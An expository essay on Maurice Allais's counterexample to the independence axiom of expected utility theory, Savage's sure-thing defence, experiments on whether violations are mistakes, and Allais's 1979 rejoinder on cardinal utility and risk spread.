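# Maurice Allais's 1979 case against the independence axiom and his answer to Savage

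## The counterexample and the axiom it attacks, 1944 to 1953

The Allais paradox is a pair of choices between gambles in which many careful people violate expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational decision under risk. Maurice Allais (1911–2010), a French economist and later a Nobel laureate, devised it in 1952 and published it in 1953 to challenge the theory, and in particular the condition economists now call the independence axiom. Leonard Savage, an American statistician who was then building his own version of the theory, violated the axiom when Allais put the choices to him, and later wrote that he had made an error. Allais saw no error, and answered him at length in a chapter published in 1979. They disagreed less about how people behave than about whether someone can understand the axiom, break it on purpose, and still choose well.

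### Expected utility and independence

A gamble is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Each outcome x has a utility, the number u(x). The expected utility of a gamble is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by that outcome's probability, so an even chance of 100 or nothing has expected utility 0.5u(100) + 0.5u(0). According to the theory, a rational person prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected utility. Utilities can differ between people and need not rise in proportion to money. Someone who values a second million less than the first can turn down a bet that is favourable on average and still obey the theory. Daniel Bernoulli proposed a rule of this kind in 1738, which is why Allais called its modern form "neo-Bernoullian".

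Why should a rational person care about this particular sum? The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave a new sort of answer in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, first published in 1944. To the edition of 1947 they added an appendix that derives the rule from axioms about preference. Their work led to a family of theorems, and Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, uses a version with three conditions. Ordering means that the person can compare any two gambles and that the comparisons are transitive. Continuity is a technical condition; roughly, a small enough change in the probabilities never overturns a strict preference. Independence concerns mixtures. For any gambles P, Q and R, and any probability α strictly between 0 and 1:

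P is at least as good as Q if and only if αP + (1 − α)R is at least as good as αQ + (1 − α)R.

Suppose someone prefers a week in Rome to a week in Oslo, and is offered a coin toss in which heads wins one of the two trips and tails wins nothing. Independence requires that person to prefer Rome as the prize for heads, and to still prefer it if tails wins a new car instead. The theorem states that a person's preferences satisfy ordering, continuity and independence exactly when the expected value of some utility function ranks gambles as that person does. Anyone who accepts ordering and continuity but rejects expected utility must therefore reject independence.

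Von Neumann and Morgenstern never stated the independence axiom. According to Fishburn and Wakker, in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, they assumed it implicitly by mixing whole classes of equally good gambles instead of single gambles. That operation makes sense only if swapping a gamble for an equally good one never changes the value of the mixture, which is already a form of independence. Jacob Marschak and John Nash were the first to publish the condition, both in the same 1950 issue of the journal *Econometrica*. Von Neumann and Morgenstern did supply the intuition that Allais would later attack, in a remark that the alternatives in a mixture are mutually exclusive, "so that no possibility of complementarity and the like exists". A left shoe gains value from a right shoe because people wear them together. When a draw delivers only one of two prizes, neither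 prize can add to the other's value in this way.

### The four gambles

Allais's example has two choices, one between A and B and one between C and D. The amounts are in millions of old francs.

| Gamble | Chance of 500 | Chance of 100 | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| C | 0 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| D | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |

Heukelom (2014), in *A history of the Allais paradox*, uses Savage's rate of 350 francs to the dollar to convert 100 million francs to about 285,000 dollars of 1952, and 500 million to about 1.4 million. On average, B pays 139 million francs compared with A's 100 million, and D pays 50 million compared with C's 11 million. Many people nonetheless prefer A to B, because A guarantees a fortune, and D to C, because the odds look much alike and D's prize is five times bigger. People who hold both preferences have Allais preferences.

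Either preference is harmless alone. The trouble comes when one looks for a single utility function that fits both. Preferring A to B requires

u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.89u(100) + 0.01u(0),

and subtracting 0.89u(100) from each side leaves

0.11u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0).

Preferring D to C requires

0.10u(500) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(100) + 0.89u(0),

and subtracting 0.89u(0) from each side leaves

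0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(100).

The two results contradict each other, whatever the values of u. It does not help to suppose that the person is very averse to risk, or that money loses its charm quickly after the first 100 million. Set u(0) at 0 and u(500) at 1. If u(100) is above 10/11 the theory prescribes A and C, and if it is below 10/11 the theory prescribes B and D. No value prescribes A and D. (The opposite mixture, B with C, is equally impossible, though few people choose it.)

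Conversable Economist's *The Allais Paradox Revisited* (2022) explains the clash in words. Options A and B share a 0.89 probability of 100, while C and D share a 0.89 probability of nothing. Without these shared outcomes, both choices reduce to the same decision over the remaining probability of 0.11.

So far the example counts against expected utility as a whole. Pinning the blame on independence takes one more step, which Mongin spells out with an auxiliary lottery ("lottery" being the technical word for a gamble). Let L give 500 with chance 10/11 and otherwise nothing. An 11 per cent chance of playing L amounts to a 10 per cent chance of 500 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing, so the four gambles become:

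- A: 100 with chance 0.11, and 100 with chance 0.89
- B: L with chance 0.11, and 100 with chance 0.89
- C: 100 with chance 0.11, and nothing with chance 0.89
- D: L with chance 0.11, and nothing with chance 0.89

A and B now mix 100 and L, respectively, with the same third gamble in the same proportion. By independence, anyone who prefers A to B must prefer 100 for sure to L. C and D mix the same pair with a different third gamble, so anyone who prefers D to C must prefer L to 100 for sure. Under independence, nobody can hold both preferences and keep a consistent ordering.

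The rewriting assumes that a gamble whose prizes are further gambles is identical to the one-stage gamble obtained by multiplying the probabilities. Mongin calls this the principle of compound lotteries. A person could in theory accept independence and still have Allais preferences by denying that B and its two-stage version are the same. Most decision theorists have nonetheless blamed independence, partly because alternatives to expected utility are easier to build if the compounding principle is kept. Allais never mentioned the principle, but he came close when he remarked that some of the people who choose A and D are familiar with the probability calculus, and so can presumably multiply the probabilities.

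### Paris, May 1952

The CNRS, the French national research centre, hosted a conference in Paris on the theory of risk in economics from 12 to 17 May 1952. Allais organized it with the statistician Georges Darmois. Nearly all the Americans present, including Savage, Marschak, Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson, defended expected utility. Allais came to call this camp the American school, although the Italian Bruno de Finetti also belonged to it. The opposition consisted of three Frenchmen trained as engineers: Allais, Pierre Massé and Georges Morlat. Samuelson presented a set of axioms with independence at its centre and argued hard for it. Savage presented a draft of the theory he would publish in 1954, which extends expected utility to cases where the probabilities are not given.

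Outside the sessions, Allais tried his questions on individual participants. He asked Savage over lunch, according to George Szpiro's *A Million for Sure*. Savage preferred A to B and D to C. So did most of the others Allais asked, according to the economist Bertrand Munier, quoted in Conversable Economist.

The documentary evidence for this famous story is thin. The published proceedings include both the papers and the discussions, but Mongin points out that the example appears in neither. It appears in a long memoir that Allais wrote that summer, which the editor printed in the same 1953 volume, and readers have since assumed that Allais presented it in a talk. The historians Sophie Jallais and Pierre-Charles Pradier (2005) reconstructed when he invented the example and first shared it. He must have invented it by the time he was working on the memoir. They accept the common view that he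 first shared it with Savage in their private conversation, and they think it unlikely that he had shown it to others before, though Allais sometimes suggested that he had. The two men had certainly been in touch already, since the letters from Allais that Heukelom lists among Savage's papers begin on 21 March 1952.

If this chronology is right, the counterexample came late in the dispute. Allais had argued abstractly and with much mathematics at the conference, but neither Savage nor Samuelson had changed his position. Mongin interprets the example as a last resort, used after ordinary means of persuasion had failed.

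### Allais's argument about the rational man

In October 1953 *Econometrica* published a long extract from the memoir as *Le Comportement de l'Homme Rationnel devant le Risque*. In it, Allais (1953) criticized the postulates of the American school. The four gambles were part of a larger argument, which Mongin reconstructs in four steps.

Both sides had already conceded that real people often violate expected utility theory. Marschak had told the conference that the theory was too rigid as a description, and Samuelson called it "rather insignificant" for explaining how actual men behave. Only Friedman strongly defended it as an empirical generalization. The remaining question was whether a rational man should follow the rule. "The problem lies here and nowhere else," Allais told the meeting. These exchanges are evidence against Heukelom's claim that Allais treated every axiom as an empirical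 claim that observation could refute directly. Allais thought everyone had already granted the empirical point, so he had little reason to invent a new example to prove it.

Allais also denied that axioms could settle whether following expected utility is rational. Deriving expected utility from axioms can show this only if rationality requires the axioms, which was the point in dispute. Some followers of von Neumann and Morgenstern, including Marschak, had come close to defining rational behaviour as behaviour that fits the axioms.

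Allais then offered what he called an abstract definition of rationality. Under it, a rational person has choices that form an ordering, uses objective probabilities where they exist, and respects stochastic dominance. Respecting dominance means never preferring a gamble to another that gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of outcome and a higher chance of reaching some level. Independence does not follow from these three conditions. Dominance settles neither of Allais's choices, because B gives a better chance than A of reaching 500 but a worse chance of reaching 100, and D differs from C in the same way.

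A simple rule, which is not Allais's own, shows that someone can meet the whole definition and still have Allais preferences. Score each gamble by its average payoff plus half of its worst possible payoff. A scores 150, B 139, C 11 and D 50, so the rule selects A and D. It orders all gambles, it uses the stated probabilities, and it never favours a dominated gamble, because moving to a dominating one raises the average and cannot lower the worst payoff. (It does break continuity as well as independence, but continuity is not on Allais's list either.)

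A defender of expected utility could easily ask why Allais's short list should have more authority than Samuelson's longer one. Mongin conjectures that Allais added the last step because he anticipated this objection. Rationality can be defined in the abstract, but one can also study the choices of people whom everyone already regards as rational. Allais called this the experimental definition of rationality, and the four gambles apply it. The people he had in mind knew the probability calculus, were "rational by general consent", and chose reflectively enough to stand by their answers in front of an opponent. If such people choose A and D, their choices are evidence about what rationality permits.

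This is the most original part of the case and also the easiest to attack. Allais picked his rational men by reputation and training. They were decision theorists at the conference and, later in 1952, the recipients of a questionnaire whose results he held back until the 1970s. Mongin doubts that passing examinations has much to do with being rational. Still, the procedure had some force against the American school, which could hardly say that Savage had failed to understand the question.

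### Security, complementarity and two conclusions

Allais gave two reasons for these choices. One is the security of a certain gain. A very prudent person takes A because it guarantees a considerable fortune, and B does not. Neither C nor D guarantees a gain, so the same person can reasonably choose between them by a bolder criterion, such as the average payoff. In his Nobel lecture, *An Outline of My Main Contributions to Economic Science*, Allais (1988) said that the example was a paradox in appearance only, and described the attitude behind it as "the preference for security in the neighbourhood of certainty". He also objected there that a rule based only on the mean of the psychological values neglects their spread around it, which he considered the basic psychological element of risk.

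His other reason is the complementarity of chances, which he stated with a further counterexample in the same article. In A, 11 chances in a hundred of winning 100 make the win certain, because the remaining 89 also bring 100, whereas in C the same 11 are the only chances of winning anything. Allais denied that a person must value them alike in both settings. This contradicts von Neumann and Morgenstern's remark about exclusive alternatives, which Samuelson had made central to his defence of independence. Although only one prize will arrive, the person holds all the chances together until the draw and may care about their combined effect.

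Mongin finds this reason less natural than the appeal to security, because it compares gambles that are never offered against each other, such as A and C, and few people deliberate that way. But it covers more cases. Morlat had shown the conference an example in which no option is certain. In the first choice, one option carries a 1 per cent risk of the guillotine, a 49 per cent chance of 1,000 francs and a 50 per cent chance of 2,000. The other carries a 2 per cent risk of the guillotine, a 48 per cent chance of 1,000 francs and a 50 per cent chance of a million. The second choice replaces a 48 per cent chance of 1,000 francs with the guillotine in both options, raising the risks of death to 49 and 50 per cent. Morlat reported that many reasonable people choose the safer option in the first choice but the chance of a million in the second, where the two risks of death seem much the same.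 That pattern violates independence just as Allais preferences do. Even here, though, a 1 per cent risk of death is close enough to safety that the appeal of certainty may partly explain the pattern.

Allais was not entirely clear about whether he wanted to show that a person can break the independence axiom and still be rational, or the stronger conclusion that obeying it can be irrational. How much these reasons prove depends on which he wanted. He was tempted by the stronger conclusion, writing that some implications of the axiom could be "entirely irrational in some psychological situations" and giving the very prudent individual as his example.

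Security and complementarity support the weak conclusion. They make Allais preferences intelligible, and the abstract definition does not rule those preferences out. But a rational person need not share them, because a taste for security, like caution with money, is optional. Someone who lacks it can choose B and D, or A and C, without any error in reasoning.

To reach the strong conclusion, Mongin has to add an idea that he finds only implicit in the 1953 article, that rationality applies to the person as well as to the choices. On this view, a rational person tries to act on general rules and is ready to answer for them. Suppose someone decides, after reflection, never to trade a guaranteed fortune for a gamble that might pay nothing, and to choose the higher average payoff when no guarantee is available. Only A and D fit these rules, so choosing C to satisfy the axiom would be a lapse.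 The argument works only for people whose rules exclude every pattern of choices that obeys the axiom, and Mongin doubts that Allais ever thought it through this far.

The weak conclusion was enough against Samuelson, who had told the conference that the axioms derive from the very notion of rationality under risk. A single rational person with Allais preferences would refute his claim, provided that the person kept those preferences after seeing which axiom they violate.

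## Savage's defence of 1954 and the experiments that tested it

Savage answered Allais in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), which grew out of his Paris draft. Its theory starts from acts instead of gambles with stated probabilities. An act assigns a consequence to every state of the world, as a bet on a horse assigns a payoff to each possible winner. If a person's preferences among acts satisfy Savage's seven postulates, they rank the acts by the expected value of some utility function, calculated with the person's own probabilities. The second postulate, P2, plays the same role as the independence axiom in the older theory, and Allais preferences violate it.

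### The businessman and the election

Savage introduced P2 with a story. A businessman is thinking of buying a property, and he believes that the next presidential election will affect its value. He decides that he would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and that he would also buy if he knew the Democrat would win. So he should buy even though he does not know who will win.

Savage called the rule behind this the sure-thing principle. If you would not prefer f to g knowing that some event had happened, and would not prefer f to g knowing that it had not, then you do not prefer f to g. If you would also definitely prefer g in one of those cases, and that case is not virtually impossible, then you definitely prefer g. Savage wrote that, apart from the ordering of preferences, he knew of "no other extralogical principle governing decisions that finds such ready acceptance".

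Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) point out in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* that this principle is not yet P2. It relies on what someone would prefer "knowing that" an event had happened, and Savage's formal theory has no term for knowledge. P2 avoids the problem by comparing four acts. Under P2, if two acts give the same result whenever an event E does not occur, replacing that shared result with any other shared result must not change the preference between them.

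Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, object that the businessman has only two acts to compare, so his story illustrates dominance better than it illustrates P2. They offer a race between three horses instead. One bet pays $100 if the first horse wins, and the other pays $100 if the second wins. If both bets are changed to also pay $100 when the third horse wins, P2 requires anyone who preferred the bet on the first horse to still prefer it, because the change adds the same payoff to both bets.

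P2 is close to the independence axiom, but it mentions only events, while independence needs probabilities from the start. Pawitan and Lee treat the two as equivalent once the probabilities are known. Mongin insists that they are not mathematically equivalent, and complains that Allais and his opponents constantly confused them. Getting from one to the other requires probabilistic equivalence, which says that two options are equally good if they give the same outcomes with the same probabilities, whichever events produce them. Savage needed this assumption to test Allais's gambles against P2, because Allais had stated the probabilities of the prizes but not the events that led to them.

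### A hundred tickets

In a passage later reprinted in an anthology as *Allais's Paradox*, Savage began with the objection to his own position, that introspection about certain hypothetical choices suggests the sure-thing principle, and with it the theory of utility, is unsatisfactory as a norm. He admitted that he had at first made such choices himself, expected many readers to do the same, and thought almost everyone would for some variant of the example.

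He changed the prizes to $500,000 and $2,500,000, and imagined a lottery that draws one of 100 numbered tickets:

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| B | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| C | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| D | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Each row gives the chances that Allais had stated.

If the draw produces a ticket from 12 to 100, A pays the same as B, and C the same as D, so Savage's choice within each pair does not matter. He therefore struck out the last column. The remaining columns are identical for A and C, and for B and D, so both problems reduce to whether he would give up a gift of $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000. He thought this reduction had "a claim to universality, or objectivity", but that the answer was a matter of "purely personal taste". He found that he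 would keep the gift, even though the gamble is worth about $2,270,000 on average. So he still preferred A to B, but now preferred C to D. A bolder person could follow the same steps and choose B and D.

Someone who sticks to A and D has to deny the principle the businessman used, and not just the more technical P2. Suppose they would keep the gift on learning that the ticket lies between 1 and 11. Then they would prefer C to D on learning this and be indifferent on learning that it does not, yet they prefer D to C while they know neither, which violates the principle. If they would rather take the gamble on learning that the ticket lies between 1 and 11, their preference for A over B violates the principle instead.

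The only answer to Savage's argument is Allais's complementarity of chances, which allows a preference about the first eleven tickets to depend on what the other 89 pay. The table makes that idea harder to defend, because once the draw has excluded tickets 12 to 100, nobody can win their prizes. However, the prudent man still has to choose before the draw.

### In what sense an error?

Savage wrote that someone who has tentatively accepted a normative theory must study the situations in which it seems to lead them astray, and decide in each one whether to keep their first impression or accept what the theory implies. He expected deduction to be of little help. This method would have allowed him to keep D and give up P2. Instead he changed from D to C, and although he still felt "an intuitive attraction" to his original choices, it seemed to him that he had "corrected an error".

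Savage granted that preferences are subjective and in one important sense cannot be wrong, but he thought they could be wrong in a "more subtle sense", which he explained only with another example. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio, which would bring the price to $2,228.41, because the difference seems trifling. Then he reflects that if he already owned the car, he would certainly not pay $93.85 for a radio, and he realizes that he has made an error.

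The comparison is apt, but it does not settle much. Dietrich and colleagues trace both cases to the same habit of mind. A difference of $93.85 looks small next to the price of a car but large by itself. Similarly, a 0.90 chance of nothing looks much like a 0.89 chance, while a 0.01 chance looks very different from no chance. Savage never explained why it is correct to consider the difference by itself. People may care too little about small differences between large amounts, or too much about small amounts considered alone. Economists often take the latter view when they explain why people are so cautious about small bets.

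Pawitan and Lee ask why Savage reversed his choice between C and D rather than the one between A and B, since P2 requires only that the two agree. Savage's answer was that he preferred the gift. They reply that his preference for A over B was the better one to reverse, and they base their argument on P6, Savage's continuity postulate, which says that a change on a small enough event never overturns a strict preference. If ticket 1 in A paid nothing, B would clearly be better, and they argue that restoring the prize on that single ticket should be too small a change to matter. But P6 guarantees only that some division of the possibilities is fine enough, and one ticket in a hundred may be too coarse, so a sufficiently cautious person can choose A and C and still satisfy all of Savage's postulates.

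The more damaging charge is that Savage's defence is circular. Malmnäs (1995), in *Allais paradox och maximering av förväntat värde*, accuses him of justifying his retreat with an argument that uses the sure-thing principle to defend that same principle. Savage's own words support the charge, since he wrote that the new way of looking at the gambles "amounts to repeated use of the sure-thing principle". Someone who doubts that shared results are irrelevant has no reason to strike out the last column.

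Dietrich and colleagues give a more favourable account of the same passage. They start from a problem raised by the philosopher John Broome. Many writers on rationality assume that people can reason their way from knowing what rationality requires to meeting the requirement. Broome doubts this because believing that a rule is required does not make its steps seem right to you, and because reasoning can only produce new attitudes, so it cannot remove an old preference that conflicts with them.

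In Dietrich and colleagues' reconstruction, Savage never uses the premise that rationality requires the sure-thing principle. He starts out preferring A to B and D to C. Looking at the table, he finds that he prefers C to D if the ticket is between 1 and 11, and is indifferent if it is not. Since the ticket might be between 1 and 11, he comes to prefer C to D. This step follows the principle without mentioning it, much as a person can draw a valid inference without first proving that the form of inference is valid. Savage then holds two opposite preferences about C and D, and one of them fades. Dietrich and colleagues compare this with his remark elsewhere in the book that when he notices his preferences run in a circle, he feels uncomfortable and finds that at least one of them is no longer a preference.

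This removes the circularity from the account of how Savage changed his mind, but an argument addressed to Allais would still be circular, because the crucial step would already have to seem right to him. Dietrich and colleagues do not claim otherwise, and they set aside whether the principle is a sound norm.

They also look for an ordinary mistake in Savage's first choice of D over C and find none. He knew every prize and probability, made no slip in calculation, and did not act against his better judgement. His picture of the problem changed. He trusted the ticket table more than the list of probabilities, which is natural for someone whose whole theory consists of acts, states and consequences. Another person could follow each step, reach the same two conflicting preferences, and find that the new one fades, or that the old one returns as soon as they look at the probabilities again.

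### Whether other people follow him

In 2010 the economist Itzhak Gilboa proposed a test that fits Savage's case well. Behaviour is rational for a person who does not wish to change it after being shown an analysis of it. By this test, choosing A and D was irrational for Savage, but whether it is irrational for anyone else depends on how that person responds to the analysis. The test is hard to apply because people may change an answer either because they have noticed something they had missed or because an expert seems to want them to.

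In a 1968 study, Kenneth MacCrimmon put choices of Allais's kind to 38 business people, and about 40 per cent initially violated the axiom. He then discussed the violations with them in interviews and let them revise their answers, which shifted towards the axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, worry that people in such a setting change their answers out of embarrassment, since the person explaining the rule is an authority on decisions. The interviews count in Savage's favour, but it is hard to say how much of the shift came from reflection.

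Dietrich and colleagues describe a fairer design, used by the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in 1974, that tested persuasion in both directions. Slovic and Tversky gave 29 people the two choices with imaginary money. Seventeen chose A and D, and the other twelve chose the safer gamble both times, A and C. Everyone then read an argument against their own answers. A fictional Dr S put Savage's case to the seventeen, and a fictional Dr A put Allais's case to the twelve. Most people in both groups kept their answers, and Dr A was slightly more persuasive. The sample is too small to show which argument is stronger, but if people had wanted to please the experimenter, more of them should have switched. In a second study, people rated how far they agreed with the arguments, and those ratings favoured Savage instead.

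Also in 1974, Herbert Moskowitz gave his subjects problems like Allais's and Morlat's, along with arguments for and against following independence. In all these experiments the arguments concerned particular gambles. Nielsen and Rehbeck note that someone persuaded to follow the axiom in such an experiment has accepted it for that problem, but may not accept it as a general rule.

MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson (1979) had 19 subjects rate written rules from zero to ten, with no gambles attached, to measure approval in the abstract. According to Nielsen and Rehbeck, MacCrimmon and Larsson did not ask anyone to compare the ratings with their own choices, so we cannot learn from the ratings what people do when they discover a conflict. Malmnäs nevertheless cites this study for the claim that most people choose A and D and stand by those choices after learning that they have departed from expected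 utility.

Some later experiments present no arguments and just let people choose again. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues review this work in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) and conclude that reconsidering tends to bring choices closer to expected utility. That helps Savage's case, since no one had urged the subjects to follow the axiom. But subjects who never see the axiom may be changing their answers for reasons unrelated to it, and Nielsen and Rehbeck doubt that one can treat the second answer as better informed than the first.

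Their own experiment showed people where their choices conflicted with rules they had accepted. They recruited 110 subjects, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, and first showed them general rules as diagrams, with coloured circles standing for unknown gambles. For each rule, subjects decided whether to let the rule make a choice for them or to choose for themselves, with real money at stake. Next, the subjects chose between actual gambles that tend to produce violations of the rules. Finally, they saw each rule they had picked beside any of their choices that broke it. They could drop the rule, change the choices, do both, or leave the conflict alone. To detect subjects who would agree to anything, the experimenters also included a reversed version of each rule. The reversed independence rule required anyone who prefers one gamble to another to prefer the mixture that contains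 the worse one.

Of the subjects, 83 per cent picked independence and 14 per cent picked its reversal. Yet 75 per cent of those who picked independence went on to violate it. Across all six rules in the study, when subjects' choices conflicted with a rule they had picked, they changed their gambles to fit the rule in 47 per cent of cases and dropped the rule in 13 per cent. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude from this that many violations are mistakes. The results for independence are less favourable to Savage. The table gives percentages of violations. Under branch independence, the rule closest to Allais's example, a preference between two gambles must not change when a part they share is replaced by another shared part. The online figures come from a follow-up with 500 people.

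| Rule and setting | Violations | Left the conflict | Dropped the rule | Changed the gambles | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 47 | 16 | 34 | 3 |
| Branch independence, laboratory | 22 | 41 | 0 | 55 | 5 |
| Reversed independence, laboratory | 29 | 38 | 28 | 24 | 10 |
| Independence, online | 471 | 40 | 24 | 31 | 5 |
| Reversed independence, online | 216 | 41 | 22 | 31 | 6 |

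The row for branch independence is the best evidence for Savage, although it rests on only 22 violations. The online rows are a problem for him, because people who had picked the absurd reversed rule changed their gambles to fit it exactly as often as people who had picked the real rule. Such changes may therefore reflect a wish to be consistent with whatever one has agreed to, or simply confusion. Subjects with above-average scores on a test of cognitive reflection were also less likely than those with below-average scores to change their gambles to fit independence (27 per cent against 36 per cent) and more likely to drop the rule (30 per cent against 17 per cent). Nielsen and Rehbeck warn that these are only correlations.

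Herweg and colleagues object to the design because absurd rules may make the real ones look better by contrast, and because only people who had endorsed a rule got the chance to reconsider it. Another problem is that the subjects approved the rules before seeing any gamble that might give them a reason to object, just as Savage had accepted his principle in general before Allais asked him about A and B.

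Herweg and colleagues ran their own version without the reversed rules and let everyone revise everything, whether or not there was a conflict. They tested four rules, including branch independence but not the full independence axiom. Some subjects saw the gambles in a grid with numbered draws along the top, much like Savage's table, and others read the same information as text. They counted a violation as a mistake if the person later changed the choices to fit the rule and ended up endorsing it, and as intentional if the person kept violating the rule and ended up rejecting it.

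Nearly 70 per cent of the violations they could classify in this way were intentional. They could clearly classify about half of the subjects, of whom 24 per cent never violated a rule, 24 per cent did so only by mistake, and 52 per cent intentionally violated at least one. Intentional violations also outnumbered mistakes for branch independence. This is the strongest evidence so far that people can look at something like Savage's table, reconsider without anyone arguing with them, and still refuse to follow him.

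It is not quite evidence for Allais's reasons, however. Herweg and colleagues chose gambles that would tempt people who want to avoid regret, the pain of seeing that the other option would have paid more, whereas Allais had appealed to security. The largest prize was also only 60 euros in their experiment and 30 dollars in Nielsen and Rehbeck's, so nobody in either experiment had to decide whether to risk a guaranteed fortune.

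## The 1979 chapter and its answer to Savage

Allais took more than twenty years to answer Savage at length. He wrote *The So-Called Allais Paradox and Rational Decisions Under Uncertainty* in 1977 and published it in 1979 at the end of *Expected Utility Hypotheses and the Allais Paradox*, a volume he edited with the Norwegian economist Ole Hagen. The chapter fills about 245 pages, a third of the book, and the book's subtitle refers to it as "Allais' Rejoinder". Savage could not reply, because he had died in 1971.

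The editors followed an English translation of Allais's 1952 memoir with papers by defenders of expected utility, including Morgenstern, Yakov Amihud, and Marschak and de Finetti, who had both been in Paris. Amihud criticized Allais in one paper and wrote a second because he thought Allais had misread the first. In the second, *A Reply to Allais*, Amihud (1979) apologizes for repeating himself and blames "a certain imprecision in the representation of my arguments by Allais".

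Morgenstern's defence was different. According to the philosopher Adrian Piper, in *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, he protested that his and von Neumann's method was never designed for cases as extreme as Allais's. This concedes a good deal, because if the axioms hold only for moderate prizes and probabilities, they cannot follow from the very notion of rationality, as Samuelson had told the Paris conference they did. Piper adds that the theory offers no way to rule out the extreme cases.

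### Why "so-called"

Allais thought there was no paradox to explain. A and D look inconsistent only to someone who assumes that a gamble is worth the average of its prizes' utilities. In his view one should first replace each sum of money with its psychological value to the person, and then consider how widely those values are spread as well as their average. A person who does this can take A because it has no spread at all, and D because its average is higher. (The name stuck anyway. Mongin reports that historians trace the first systematic use of the word "paradox" for the example to this same volume.)

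Allais's account requires psychological value to be a real quantity that exists apart from any gamble. Economists call a measure of it cardinal utility. Besides ranking 500 million above 100 million and 100 million above nothing, cardinal utility compares the differences between them, so one can ask whether the first 100 million matters more to someone than the next 400 million. Allais put such questions to people directly. In one, which involved no risk, he asked whether they preferred inheriting 10 million to inheriting nothing more strongly than they preferred inheriting 150 million to inheriting 10 million.

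Bouyssou and Vansnick, in *'Utilité cardinale' dans le certain et choix dans le risque*, list four things that Allais thought any theory of risk must include: the psychological value of money, the way people may distort stated probabilities, the average of the psychological values, and their dispersion around that average. The expected utility formula clearly includes the first and third. Its defenders answer that the utility function also covers the fourth, since someone who dislikes risk will have a more sharply curved function.

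Allais rejected that answer. He argued in 1953, and again in 1979, that if a function of the expected utility kind exists at all, it must be identical to cardinal utility, apart from the choice of a zero and a unit. Ranking gambles by its average would then leave out attitudes to spread entirely. A fifty-fifty gamble between outcomes of value 0 and 2 would have to be as good as an outcome of value 1 for certain, and no rational person could prefer the certain outcome. When he first made this argument, it applied to many neo-Bernoullians, who assumed that the two functions were the same.

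### The case for keeping the two functions apart

Savage denied that strength of preference under certainty exists, or at least that anyone can measure it. The economist Mark Machina took a similar view in 1981. He wrote that if Allais asked him whether he would prefer 400 million to 200 million more intensely than 300 million to 100 million, he would ask what the question meant. Allais had pointed out in his 1952 memoir that hardly anyone hesitates over such questions when one difference is vastly larger than the other. Piper objects that Allais never explains what makes two differences equal, and a cardinal scale needs equal differences.

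Other defenders, among them de Finetti in the 1979 volume, could accept that strength of preference exists, because they said that the function in the expected utility formula measures something else. As HET Website's *The Early Debates* explains, the theory begins with a person's preferences among gambles and derives the function from them. Suppose someone finds 100 for certain exactly as good as a 10/11 chance of 500. If nothing has utility 0 and 500 has utility 1, then 100 has utility 10/11, and the number means no more than that. Any dislike of risk has already affected the person's answer, and therefore the number.

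Allais introduced an axiom in 1979, which he called cardinal isovariation, to show that the two functions must nevertheless coincide. Under this axiom, if every prize in a gamble rises by the same amount of psychological value, the certain outcome that a person finds as good as the gamble must rise by that amount too. Allais claimed that anyone who satisfies this axiom and maximizes expected utility must have a utility function identical to cardinal utility.

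Bouyssou and Vansnick disprove this by showing that the axiom also allows utility to be an exponential function of psychological value. For instance, suppose a person assigns utility 1 − (1/2)^v to an outcome of value v. A fifty-fifty gamble between values 0 and 2 has an average utility of 0.375, the same as a certain value of about 0.678. Raising both prizes by 1 raises the average utility to 0.6875, the same as a certain value of about 1.678. The certain equivalent has risen by exactly 1, as the axiom requires. This person maximizes expected utility but still dislikes spread, since the first gamble has an average value of 1 and is worth only about 0.678 to them.

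The functions coincide only under the stronger condition that the certain outcome equivalent to a fifty-fifty gamble always lies halfway between the two prizes in psychological value. A person who cares about spread will reject this condition, so Allais cannot assume it without assuming his conclusion.

Bouyssou and Vansnick still find some support for Allais's view. They imagine a person who accepts all the axioms of expected utility but whose two functions differ, and ask what could justify the difference. The natural answers are regret, disappointment, or a dislike of running risks, but every analysis of these feelings that they knew of led to a model that violated the axioms. They therefore suspect that a strict believer in the axioms has little reason to distinguish the two functions. Allais was wrong that the functions must be the same, but defenders of expected utility still had to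 explain why they differ.

The argument from the four gambles does not depend on this dispute, because no utility function fits Allais preferences, whatever the function measures. If cardinal utility exists, it offers an explanation of why someone might choose that way.

### A rule that counts spread

A small example, not taken from Allais's chapter, shows how such a rule can work. Let nothing, 100 and 500 have psychological values of 0, 1 and 2, so the steps from nothing to 100 and from 100 to 500 each have size 1. A gamble's average value is the sum of each step multiplied by the chance of reaching it. B offers a 0.99 chance of at least 100 and a 0.10 chance of 500, so its average value is 0.99 + 0.10 = 1.09. The new rule squares each chance before adding, which gives B a score of 0.9801 + 0.01 = 0.9901.

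Squaring the chances penalizes spread. If the same gamble is played twice, independently, the chance that both plays reach a given step is the square of the chance that a single play does, so the score is the average value of the worse result. The worse of two results equals their average minus half the gap between them. The score is therefore the gamble's average value minus half the expected gap between two plays.

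| Gamble | Average value | Penalty for spread | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1.09 | 0.0999 | 0.9901 |
| C | 0.11 | 0.0979 | 0.0121 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.02 |

Moving from A to B raises the average by 0.09, and so does moving from C to D. Someone who counts only averages must make both moves or neither. But the first move adds 0.0999 to the penalty, and the second adds only 0.0821. The rule therefore ranks A above B and D above C.

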